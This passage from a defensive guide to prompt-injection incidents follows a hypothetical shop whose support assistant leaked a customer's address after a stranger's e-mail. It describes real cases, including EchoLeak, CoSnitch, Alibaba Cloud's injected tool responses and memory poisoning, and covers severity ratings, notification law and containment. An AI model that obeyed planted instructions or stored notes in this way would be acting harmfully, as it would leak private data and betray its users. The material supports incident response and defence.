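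An injection of this kind enters the model's input twice. When the user clicks the link, a stranger's text enters as part of the user's message, as in RovoBlast. Weeks later, the user asks for a recommendation, and the note comes back from memory looking like the user's own preference. An investigator who reads only the later conversation will find an honest question and no outside content.

Microsoft labels such cases inconsistently. In its post, it calls hidden text in documents a form of XPIA but doesn't apply the term to links or pasted prompts. It later lists memory poisoning in general among the XPIA techniques its products defend against. It maps the campaign to the parent entry in MITRE's catalogue, AML.T0051, without choosing between direct, indirect and triggered. That is probably the best choice available, because the campaign has features of all three.

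For the shop, the risk depends on who shares a memory. If each member of staff has their own, a planted note affects one person's work, but if the support desk shares one, a single e-mail could influence the answers every colleague gets until someone removes the note. The team should therefore answer the first two questions for when the text first entered, and the last two for every session that has read the note since.

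### Instructions from a trusted supplier

*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a December 2026 case in which the instructions came from a cloud provider. A developer was making ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, and after about an hour they began to fail. Some calls returned English text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text contained a request for information the queries didn't need, including the computer's login name, the developer's e-mail address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own instructions.

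Alibaba Cloud confirmed it had sent the text. It described the responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop writing such countermeasures as prompts. It said a high rate of calls had triggered them, but has not explained why the developer also received the text in reply to a single request. The developer handed over nothing, and there is no sign that any agent did.

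Microsoft's definition of indirect injection requires a malicious third party. Alibaba Cloud says it was protecting its service, so it is unclear whether this was an attempted indirect injection under that definition. Triage shouldn't depend on the motive, because the fix is the same whether or not the third party was malicious. An agent that complied would have given away private data because of text in a tool result, against its user's wishes.

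The developer also checked the connection's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. As The Hacker News points out, a valid certificate shows where a response came from, not whether its instructions are safe to follow. Similarly, the shop's assistant might consult the tracking service of a courier the shop has a contract with. The contract is a good reason to believe a delivery date in the response, but it gives the assistant no reason to follow instructions there.

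### Misleading text without a command

Some text misleads a model without containing an instruction. Suppose someone e-mails the shop, falsely claiming that they are the account holder's husband and that the couple has moved house. The assistant accepts the claim and discloses where the last parcel went. The e-mail contains no instruction, so it is not an injection under a strict definition. It would count as one under the broad definition that SC Media attributes to OWASP, which covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

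Planted memories often contain no instructions. Microsoft warns of false facts in memory as well as instructions, and the most aggressive prompts it found were attempts to store a company's complete marketing copy. Storing the text takes a command, but a stored sentence praising a product can bias later recommendations without containing one.

One way to sort such cases is to imagine a careful new employee who treats the e-mail purely as information. If that employee would probably make the same mistake, the e-mail is an ordinary deception, and even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would fall for it. The shop then needs to check the claim, for example by asking for proof of identity before disclosing an address. If the employee would see only an odd passage unrelated to the parcel, the model has treated data as an instruction, and the case is an injection.

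The test won't classify every case. A CV that exaggerates is ordinary deception and one with a hidden order to approve it is an injection, but many cases fall between these, such as a CV containing text written in the style of an official assessment. A team can leave those cases unlabeled and still act on the answers to the four questions.

### What the answers change

Whether an injection is direct or indirect affects which inputs the team should distrust. After the e-mailed injection, the shop should distrust every e-mail, not only this sender's, because anyone can write to the support address. It should also check other fields that strangers can fill in, starting with the delivery note. The chat is harder to protect because its purpose is to follow the user's instructions. There the shop can accept the customer's requests but stop treating them as authority to open other people's orders.

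The type of injection also affects whom to warn. In a direct injection, the attacker sees any warning shown on the user's screen. In an indirect one, the user is normally innocent, and both the staff who opened the ticket and colleagues who may receive something similar need to know what it did. If the attack used a crafted link, everyone who may have received it needs a warning, including those who haven't clicked yet. The customer whose address leaked is a victim in every case and won't see a warning inside the assistant.

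Some fixes work against only one class of injection. If the shop requires approval before the assistant sends a reply, this can stop an injection in the ticket view, provided the staff member reads the draft and notices the wrong address. It does nothing in the chat, because the attacker is the one who gives the approval. Marking outside text for the model may help with e-mails, but not with an attacker's chat messages, because chat is where the model normally gets its instructions. Blocking the attacker's account is some use in the chat if customers have to log in, but very little against e-mail, where a new address is free.

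A limit on lookups works for both. The rule that ties each lookup to the customer who sent the ticket can also apply in the chat, using the customer's login. An e-mail address is weaker proof of identity than a login, since a sender can forge it. But if the assistant can reply only to the address on the ticket, the forger gains little, because the customer's details go to the customer.

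## Rating severity and deciding who must be told

The shop's engineers have traced the leaked address to a stranger's e-mail and now have to decide how urgently to fix the flaw and whom to tell. Urgency depends mostly on what an attacker could do with the flaw, while most legal duties to notify depend on what has already happened to somebody's data. A flaw can therefore be urgent to fix without creating a legal duty to notify anyone, or the reverse.

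### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes the table its security staff use as a guide when rating reported flaws in AI systems. For prompt injection, the rating depends on the attack's effect and on whether it requires a user to do anything.

| What the injection allows | Rating |
|---|---|
| Taking another user's data, or privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
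| The same effects, with some user interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influencing or manipulating the model's output | Content-related issue, with no severity level |

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but it gives no success rate or number of victims at which a rating would change. Extracting the system prompt is "not in scope", however confidential the prompt is. That makes sense if developers write every system prompt assuming users will read it. If the shop had put its database password in the prompt, the leak would be serious, but the fix would be to move the password. Microsoft does rate the extraction of another user's input, as Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

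Here is how the table applies to three variants of the shop's incident:

| Variant | Rating |
|---|---|
| The assistant answers tickets at night without staff, and an e-mail makes it send out another customer's address | Critical |
| The assistant only drafts the reply, and an employee has to press "send" | Important |
| The e-mail makes the assistant tell an employee, wrongly, that the sender is owed a refund | Content-related issue |

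The real incident falls between the first two. An employee opened the ticket and asked the assistant to deal with it, which is literally a user interaction. But staff do that with every ticket, so the attacker could count on it. Critical is therefore the better rating.

The lack of a severity level is harder to accept for the refund variant, because the shop loses money if the employee believes the assistant and pays. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced Microsoft's classification, originally assigned a higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response or if it fed into decisions that affected them. It excluded cases where only the attacker saw the result. The shop would do well to use that older test internally, because it covers the refund. Microsoft (2026) also acknowledges that an injection which only biases a summary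 can have meaningful effects in a company.

The shop should also note how much data the flaw could expose, because a flaw that exposes one address gets the same rating as one that exposes every order. The shop's lookup tool is unrestricted, so an attacker who kept sending messages could collect addresses one at a time.

### What bug bounties exclude

Companies make a similar distinction in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty, which has the 50% rule for third-party injections, accepts problems that don't meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues submitted with clear recommendations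 for a fix.

Google's current AI bounty, launched in October 2025, probably pays nothing for a prompt injection by itself but can pay for one that causes a data leak or an unauthorised change. That would explain why press accounts of the programme seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, while heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* lists injections among the qualifying bugs if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account.

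Google's most serious category is an attack that modifies a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. For flagship products such as Search and Gemini, Google pays up to $20,000 for reporting such an attack and up to $15,000 for reporting one that leaks sensitive data. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the top reward to $30,000.

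Academics and bug hunters have asked Google to widen the scope of its AI bug bounty, mainly to include jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) of Google summarized this feedback as "do more". They replied that a jailbreak's impact is hard to assess because it typically affects only the user's own session. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible.

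They also said that when Google's staff can't reproduce the behaviour described in any language model report, they can't tell whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong or the behaviour occurs once in a hundred tries. Even so, about one in six of the more than 140 reports in the first year led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bounty programme.

These are good reasons to exclude jailbreaks, but they apply less well to indirect injection. An indirect injection reaches somebody else's session, so its impact is easier to assess. Duplicates and endless variants remain a problem, but paying for an attack's effect rather than its wording helps with both. If ten differently worded e-mails reach the same tool through the same channel, the company can count them as one flaw and fix the channel.

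Google said in 2024 that it would keep reviewing the scope of its bug bounty and fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks. Its 2025 programme still excludes jailbreaks because Google considers a bounty the wrong format for content problems. It asks people to report these problems inside the product, where the report can include the model and the context. OpenAI runs private bounties for certain kinds of harmful content, such as biological risks.

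The companies differ most on injections that change what an assistant tells its user over a long period. If a planted memory of the kind Microsoft found only biases recommendations, Microsoft's severity table would classify it as a content-related issue. Google's bounty covers persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which might include such a memory. OpenAI would require a researcher to show a harmful action or a leak, unless it made a case-by-case exception.

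Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Reports also typically earn nothing if they describe a kind of vulnerability for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations. Microsoft could apply that exclusion to many injections, since it is working on general defences against them. Inference manipulation, the category that contains prompt injection, pays at most $8,000, compared with $30,000 for code injection. A researcher whose injection leaks data may earn more under information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000, because Microsoft gives the highest award for which a report qualifies.

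A separate Microsoft bounty, open only to participants in a hacking event in early 2026, excluded agents that customers had built insecurely. If the shop had built its assistant on such a platform, it would have been responsible for finding the unrestricted lookup tool itself.

### EchoLeak from report to repair

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. An attacker could e-mail someone an injection, and Copilot would read it, gather private material and send that material to the attacker. This indirect injection was zero-click, meaning the recipient didn't have to click on anything.

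The security startup Aim Security found the flaw after spending about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. It called this class of flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside an organisation makes a model reach privileged data. The term is another name for the confused deputy problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the exposed data could have included everything available to Copilot, such as chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected text and its removal of links.

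| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim discovers the flaw and contacts Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first repair and reserves a CVE number |
| May 2025 | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw and completes the repair |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim publish |

Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a fix, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

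Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected its customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's disclosure listed no exploitation in the wild, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of any customer being targeted, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently.

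These statements agree, but they aren't fully independent. Microsoft runs the servers and has the best records, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. Customers would have struggled to check because, according to Gruss, the attack made Copilot hide the source of its instructions. The fair conclusion is that there is no public evidence of exploitation.

### Where CVSS fits badly

Most security teams are used to sorting flaws by their Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which runs from 0 to 10. Assessors rate several properties, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential data is at risk, and a formula turns the ratings into a score. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a public vulnerability database, lists two scores for EchoLeak: 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NIST.

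Both used version 3.1 of the system and agreed on most properties. An attacker could use EchoLeak over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by the user, and the loss of confidentiality was high. They disagreed on two others:

| Property | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (does the harm spread beyond the flawed component's own security authority?) | Changed | Unchanged |
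| Integrity (can the attacker alter data?) | Low impact | No impact |

Changing the scope alone would raise NIST's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the small impact on integrity accounts for the rest of the difference. Scope is fairly clear when a program breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the host computer, but much less clear when an assistant leaks documents it already had permission to read. An assessor could treat Copilot and the document store as separate components or as a single service, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

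The shop would face the same difficulty with its own incident. In CVSS, a low-complexity attack is one that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully, while a high-complexity attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works 30% of the time fits neither description well, because the attacker can't control the model's random choices but can easily try again by sending another e-mail.

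The assessor also has to decide whether opening a ticket counts as user interaction and whether the scope changed. Even if everyone agrees that the confidentiality impact is high and that there is no other impact, the score can range from 5.3 (Medium) to 8.6 (High) depending on those three choices.

A later flaw in the same product had even odder ratings. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, labels the flaw Critical but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, only Medium. The score assumes that the attack requires some action by a user, and for such flaws Microsoft's own severity table would suggest Important. The notice doesn't explain the difference. A company that sorts flaws by label would put this one beside EchoLeak, but sorting by score would put it well below.

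The standard descriptions also fit poorly. EchoLeak's entry attributes the flaw to "improper neutralization of special elements", a category that suits SQL injection better than an e-mail in ordinary English, which may have no special elements to neutralise.

Exploit forecasts can also be misleading. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 it gave EchoLeak about 7%, higher than roughly 94% of the flaws it covers. But EchoLeak affected only a service hosted by Microsoft, which had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier, so no customer could still be running the old version.

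Studies of larger samples point to similar weaknesses. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems, and the scores barely varied between types of attack. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, gives the example of a malicious insider threat, which has the same CVSS severity whether the company runs the model itself or uses someone else's servers.

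*SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages for agents. Those with prompt injection problems had a mean CVSS score of 3.57, and those that exposed data had a mean of only 1.84. The study's own language-model judge still marked the data-exposing skills as suspicious. The study presents these low scores as a failure of CVSS, but that depends on the judge being right. A data leak can also score very high under CVSS, as EchoLeak did at 9.3.

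OWASP is developing an alternative. According to an unsigned web page, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, version 0.8 appeared in March 2026 and adds factors such as an agent's autonomy and the range of its tools to CVSS. These factors matter for the shop, because the lookup tool determines most of the possible damage. Assessors would still need to use judgement, since they could disagree about autonomy as easily as about scope.

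For now, the shop should set priorities by effect, reach and measured success rate. If a business partner asks for a CVSS score, the team should send it with the full list of choices it depends on.

### Who must be told

A flaw that nobody has exploited is not in itself a breach of personal data, even if it scores 9.3, as EchoLeak did. The shop's injection might score much lower, but it disclosed a real customer's address to a stranger. Three EU laws are most likely to matter to a company that sells in the EU.

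| Law | Who reports to the authorities | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The company that decides why and how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The manufacturer of a product with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
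| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | Normally 15 days at most, and less for deaths and some other cases |

The GDPR is the one that most clearly covers the shop. Its definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so the shop may have to report the leak even if the assistant just looked up the wrong order. Under European Data Protection Board guidance, a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. For the shop, that was probably when staff found the address in the sent mail. The engineers shouldn't wait for the 20 replays to finish, because the shop can send an initial notice and add details later.

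The shop can't safely assume that the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, because a stranger has a woman's home address and she has complained about it. If the risk to her is high, for example because the stranger has been harassing her, Article 34 also requires the shop to tell her without undue delay. She already knows that someone has her address, but she may not know how they got it. The shop should also search its other sent replies for addresses that don't belong to the recipient, because the authority will want an approximate number of people affected.

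If the shop decides no notice is necessary, it still has to keep an internal record of the breach. A supplier that processes data for the shop, such as a company that hosts the assistant, has to tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. A team should check the current text of the law before relying on either version.

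The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements follow on 11 December 2027. The Act covers hardware and software that companies place on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover an assistant that exists only on the shop's website. If the shop also distributes a phone app that depends on the assistant, the app may count as a product and the assistant's servers as part of it. If an attacker then used an e-mail to steal customers' data through the app, that could be evidence of an actively exploited vulnerability, which the shop would have to report. A flaw like EchoLeak, with no known exploitation, would not trigger that duty.

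The AI Act's reporting rule applies to fewer companies because it covers only high-risk systems. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A leaked address might count as such a breach, but an ordinary shop's support assistant isn't a high-risk system. The recruiter's CV-scoring system would be, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. One candidate who manipulates that system with hidden text has probably not caused a serious incident, but an injection that made it reject applicants because of their ethnic origin could well cause one.

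As adopted in 2024, Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission has since proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider should check the amended Act for the date that applies to its system.

None of these laws requires the shop to publish a CVE entry for a flaw in its own website. Microsoft published one for the June 2026 Copilot flaw, citing transparency, although it had already fixed the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. On a smaller scale, the shop could tell the supplier of its assistant software which channel and tool were involved, since other shops may have the same unrestricted lookup.

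## Containing the damage in a live feature

While the shop works out whom to notify, its assistant is still answering tickets, and the stranger can write again. Containment means stopping further harm before anyone has fixed the cause. It has to begin when staff find the address in the sent mail, even though nobody knows yet whether an injection or a mistaken lookup caused the leak.

Reproducing the leak takes hours. Suppose the engineers need four hours, and the stranger sends an e-mail every ten minutes that staff pass to the assistant. If each e-mail has a 30% chance of causing a leak, those 24 e-mails would cause about seven more leaks, and the chance of no leak would be roughly 1 in 5,000. If the shop switches the assistant off while the engineers investigate and the report is a false alarm, it loses only a few hours of fast service.

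Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that a team be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. In a related post, Microsoft advises investigating while containment is under way. The engineers can replay the e-mail in the isolated copy while the live assistant runs with fewer tools, and they shouldn't restore the tools just because the first few replays fail to reproduce the problem.

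Acting early is harder to justify when the step is disruptive. Closing the shop's website chat on the busiest day of the year because of one vague complaint might harm customers more than the suspected leak would. A team therefore needs to know in advance which steps cause little disruption and are easy to undo.

### From one tool to the whole feature

The table gives plausible times for the shop, with the steps running roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

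| Step | Time | What it stops | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off one tool | Minutes | Everything that tool can do | Answers about orders, if the tool is the order lookup |
| Make the assistant read-only | Minutes | Sending messages and changing records | Immediate replies, since staff have to send each one |
| Cut outbound connections | Up to an hour | Data leaving in web requests | Courier tracking |
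| Revoke access tokens | Up to an hour | All access that depends on them | Any other service that shares them |
| Disconnect a data source | Up to a few hours | New planted text from that source | Answers that depend on it |
| Disable the assistant | Minutes | All of the above | The whole service |

These times assume that someone has already built and tested the switches. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a team avoids an outage if it can revoke an agent's access to a single connector in minutes, without redeploying the application. If the team can only turn the whole assistant on or off, its only quick option is also the most disruptive. Disabling everything is still the right first move when the harm is serious and nobody can tell which tool is causing it.

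Which tool to switch off depends on how the data gets out. The injected e-mail needed the order lookup to find the address and the send tool to deliver it, so switching off either would have stopped that leak. An attacker in the website chat needs only the lookup, because the answer appears on their own screen. Switching off the lookup therefore blocks both routes. A read-only assistant can't send e-mails, but it can still show one customer another's address in the chat.

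Cutting outbound connections would help against an attack like the uploaded-file attack on Rovo, which sent data out in a web request. It wouldn't have stopped the shop's leak, because that data left through the shop's own mail server.

An access token is a digital key that lets the assistant's software use another system, and is different from the tokens of text that a model reads. If an injection has exposed the key, the shop must revoke it, because the attacker could use it without the assistant. Otherwise, replacing the key achieves little. The e-mail misused the assistant's access without stealing anything, and another injection could do the same with a new key.

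Some quick measures are less reliable. Microsoft includes filters and lists of blocked inputs in its first hour of response, but calls such lists "a losing proposition" as a permanent fix because attackers adapt. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project of the standards body OASIS, suggests lowering the temperature of a simple chatbot, but this could also make an injection succeed more often.

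The coalition also wants teams to make forensic copies before containment. The shop shouldn't wait for copies before taking a reversible step like switching off the lookup, which leaves the evidence intact. It does have to make them before resetting the assistant's memory or deleting a conversation, because those steps destroy evidence.

### Removing planted text

Switching off a tool does not remove the injected text. If the shop also lets the assistant search closed tickets for similar cases, the stranger's e-mail could remain in at least four places besides the original ticket.

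The search index holds its own copy of each ticket, usually in pieces, along with embeddings, the lists of numbers that the search compares. Deleting the ticket doesn't necessarily delete the copy or the embeddings. A cache may hold a passage or a finished answer. The conversation history goes back into the model's input whenever someone continues the thread, and the shop's reply may quote the e-mail. The assistant may also have saved a note in memory based on what it read.

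Memory is the hardest to check because the harm can come much later. Microsoft (2026) gives a hypothetical example that reflects research on real systems. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

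Searching for the attacker's exact words can miss notes in which the assistant paraphrased them, so the team should review everything the assistant stored during or after any session in which it read the e-mail. This requires a record of where each note came from, which Microsoft recommends keeping. Microsoft 365 Copilot already logs changes to memory, and administrators can use Microsoft's compliance tools to find and remove stored items. Tracing a memory from its source to the later answers it influenced is still a goal.

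If the shop has no such records, it can restore the memory from a backup, but it will lose every legitimate note saved since that backup. The backup must predate the e-mail's arrival, because one made just before the leak might already contain the planted note. The shop should also mark the later backups, because routinely restoring one could bring the note back.

The coalition's procedure for a poisoned index is to remove the suspect item, have people review it, and rebuild the index with new embeddings. For memory, the procedure is to suspend access to the suspect entries, send analysts a snapshot, and then delete or relabel the entries. The shop should finish by repeating the searches that used to bring up the e-mail and reading the model's complete input. A harmless answer isn't enough, because the model may have received the injected text and ignored it.

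### CoSnitch and the limits of a server-side fix

CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) is a set of flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one of them let a web page plant text in a user's saved memory when the user asked for a summary, and the summary itself looked ordinary. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fix on 18 August 2026.

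The planted text had no expiry date. It survived a change of password, the revocation of all sessions and the re-enrolment of the device, and it stayed until the user deleted it in the memory settings. Those measures are standard after an account break-in because they shut out an intruder. In this case there was no intruder left to shut out, only a note in the user's own account. Varonis also found that the change left no log entry that security software would flag. (The memory logs described above belong to Microsoft's business product.)

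Sources disagree on whether users need to do anything. Microsoft's security notice rates the flaw Critical, lists no exploitation, and says that the company has fully mitigated it and customers need not act. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* also reports that users need not act. But Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), published a day after the fix, recommends auditing memory entries and removing suspicious ones. United Nations University calls a manual review and reset the only reliable way to clear planted text.

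Both sides could be right, because a change on Microsoft's servers can prevent new planted notes without deleting old ones. The notice doesn't mention any clean-up of existing memories. Few users are likely to have such a note, since nobody has reported an attack. But the lack of reports is less reassuring than usual if the change left so little trace, and the notice credits three people with finding the flaw, so an attacker might have found it too. Sri Lanka CERT's advice is worth following, since checking saved memories takes a few minutes.

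### What the incident guides prescribe

A team without its own procedure can start from a published one. The table compares the procedures for handling an injection in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), the coalition's prompt injection playbook and Microsoft's March 2026 playbook.

| Guide | Main steps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Quarantine suspicious sessions, limit queries, restrict access to the model and warn users | Removing planted text from memory and search indexes |
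| Coalition for Secure AI | Suspend the session, filter the retrieved documents or disable the agent, depending on the channel, then alert the security team and log the incident | Cleaning memory and finding other affected users |
| Microsoft | Find out which AI tools staff use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and keep watching | Removing planted text, and guidance for a feature the company built itself |

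OWASP's example time limits for a critical incident are 15 minutes to begin containment, 4 hours to remove the cause and 8 hours to restore service. Fifteen minutes is realistic if the shop has a switch ready. Four hours may be enough to delete a planted e-mail, but the team can't remove the model's tendency to follow such text by any deadline.

OWASP's steps for removing the cause mostly deal with the model, such as verifying model files, cleaning training data and retraining. The shop rents its model, and the attacker never altered it, so most of these steps don't apply. The list has no step for cleaning the index, which is surprising given that OWASP describes attacks that poison a searchable document collection.

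The coalition covers nearly everything the shop needs, but spreads it over several playbooks. The prompt injection playbook has branches for user input, web content and an agent's configuration. An e-mail fits none of these exactly, though a team could treat it as a retrieved document. The first step is also to check for known attack templates, so a newly worded injection might not trigger the playbook at all. Instructions for cleaning memory and indexes are in separate playbooks that the prompt injection playbook doesn't mention, so a team that followed it exactly could close the incident with the planted note still in place.

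Microsoft wrote its playbook for staff who use AI tools, such as an analyst whose summariser reads hidden text in a link. Each step is tied to Microsoft's own products, so the playbook is concrete for a business that has them but less useful to the shop's engineers. Microsoft's separate posts on memory cover part of what those engineers still need.

The shop's best starting point is the coalition's general list, which matches containment to the type of system. The steps are to disable tools for an agent, quarantine sources for a system that searches documents, and reset memory where there is any. The shop could add OWASP's time limits and attach the memory and index playbooks to the prompt injection playbook.

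### Finding out who was affected

To establish the scope of an incident, the team needs to know which users encountered the planted text and what the assistant read and sent under its influence. Meghnagi and colleagues would also ask what the compromised session could reach. In the shop's case, it could reach every order, but the assistant may have opened only a handful. The repair has to protect all the orders, while the duty to notify depends mainly on the ones the assistant opened or disclosed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, a company may struggle to prove what anyone accessed. It may then have to plan as if everything within reach had been accessed.

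The engineers should first find every session whose input contained the e-mail, including sessions that received it through search or memory. According to Microsoft (2026), logs from its Copilot and Azure services record who started an interaction, when, and which resources it involved. A search by user name can identify the employee who opened the ticket, but the team must trace the content to find the stranger who sent the e-mail.

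The attacker may also have sent differently worded e-mails, so the engineers should also search by effect, listing every lookup in which the order belonged to someone other than the sender of the ticket. Suppose the assistant handled 9,000 tickets in three months and the query returns 41 such lookups. Staff find an innocent explanation for 37, such as a question about a gift. Three of the other four led to replies that contained a stranger's address, which gives the shop two more victims than it knew about. In the fourth, the assistant opened a customer's record but didn't disclose the address.

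If the text arrived through a link, the search is different. For the promotional links that planted notes in assistants' memories, Microsoft suggests searching e-mail and chat messages for the links, then using click records to find who opened them. Its search tool covers up to 30 days of raw data, but a planted note can last much longer, so the memory itself still needs checking even if the search finds nothing.

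An ordinary database query is safer and more accurate than a language model for comparing the owner of an order with the sender of a ticket. If a model searched all 9,000 tickets for suspicious ones, the planted text would enter its input too. The coalition warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and recommends running them in isolation. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a model's safety rules may also make it refuse to analyse hostile text. They suggest arranging access to an alternative beforehand, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment.

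OWASP also counts decisions that were based on the compromised output. If an employee paid a refund because the assistant wrongly recommended it, deleting the e-mail won't recover the money. The team should review refunds and any notes that staff copied from the assistant into customer records.

### The shop's first day

Suppose the website chat receives 60 questions an hour, 40 of them about orders, and an employee needs four minutes to answer each one. The stranger's e-mail arrived two weeks ago. The incident might then go like this:

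| Time | Decision | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Staff find the address in the sent mail and declare an incident | None |
| 09:10 | Switch off the order lookup in the chat and the ticket view | Customers with questions about orders wait for an employee |
| 09:20 | Let the assistant draft replies but not send them | Replies to tickets take longer |
| 09:30 | Copy the logs, memory and index, then start the replays and the search for other victims | None |
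| 13:00 | Keep the lookup off, although the replays point to the e-mail | Another afternoon of waiting in the chat |
| 15:00 | Switch off the assistant in the ticket view after finding a planted note in the memory that staff share | Staff write every reply themselves |
| 17:00 | Restore the memory from before the e-mail arrived, remove the e-mail and rebuild the ticket index | Staff lose two weeks of saved notes |
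| 09:00 next day | Let the assistant draft replies to tickets again, without the lookup | Staff still look up orders by hand |

The decision at 09:10 adds 160 minutes of work an hour, which would occupy almost three employees. Shutting down the whole chat would add 240 minutes, which would occupy four. A manager with spare staff could reasonably choose the full shutdown until the engineers know more, because the difference is small.

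The lookup should stay off until the software limits each customer to their own orders, which is a permanent repair rather than containment. The chat didn't cause this leak, but it uses the same unrestricted lookup. By 13:00, there is considerable pressure to restore the lookup, since keeping it off until 17:00 will make another 160 customers wait.

Before the engineers found the note at 15:00, the team might reasonably have thought that switching off two tools was enough. If the engineers had stopped investigating once they found the e-mail, the note would still have been there when the tools were switched back on.

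Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the response, with explicit criteria for ending it. A week without suspicious lookups would be a poor criterion for the shop, which had four in three months. If they came at random, about three weeks in four would pass without one even if nobody had fixed anything. When the shop turns the lookup back on, it should deliberately test the assistant and set an alert for any attempt to open another customer's order.

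## Screening and marking what the model reads

The shop has removed the stranger's e-mail, but anyone can send another. The shop's software can mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, or run the text through a classifier that looks for injections. The model's provider can also train the model to ignore instructions in such text. All three defences are probabilistic, so the shop needs to know how much each one lowers the attack success rate and how much legitimate mail it disrupts.

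### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is Microsoft's name for three techniques for marking untrusted text. In each, the software changes the text in a recognisable way. The system prompt describes the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in any text that has it.

| Mode | What the software does to an e-mail | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after it | Gives little protection once an attacker knows the marker |
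| Datamarking | Puts a special character between its words | Suits some kinds of text badly, such as program code |
| Encoding | Converts it into a code such as base64, which turns any text into a string of letters, digits and symbols | Weaker models misread it |

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the modes on three OpenAI models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They generated 1,000 documents containing injections meant to make the model answer with a single keyword. An attack counted as a success only if the model abandoned its task, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword did not count.

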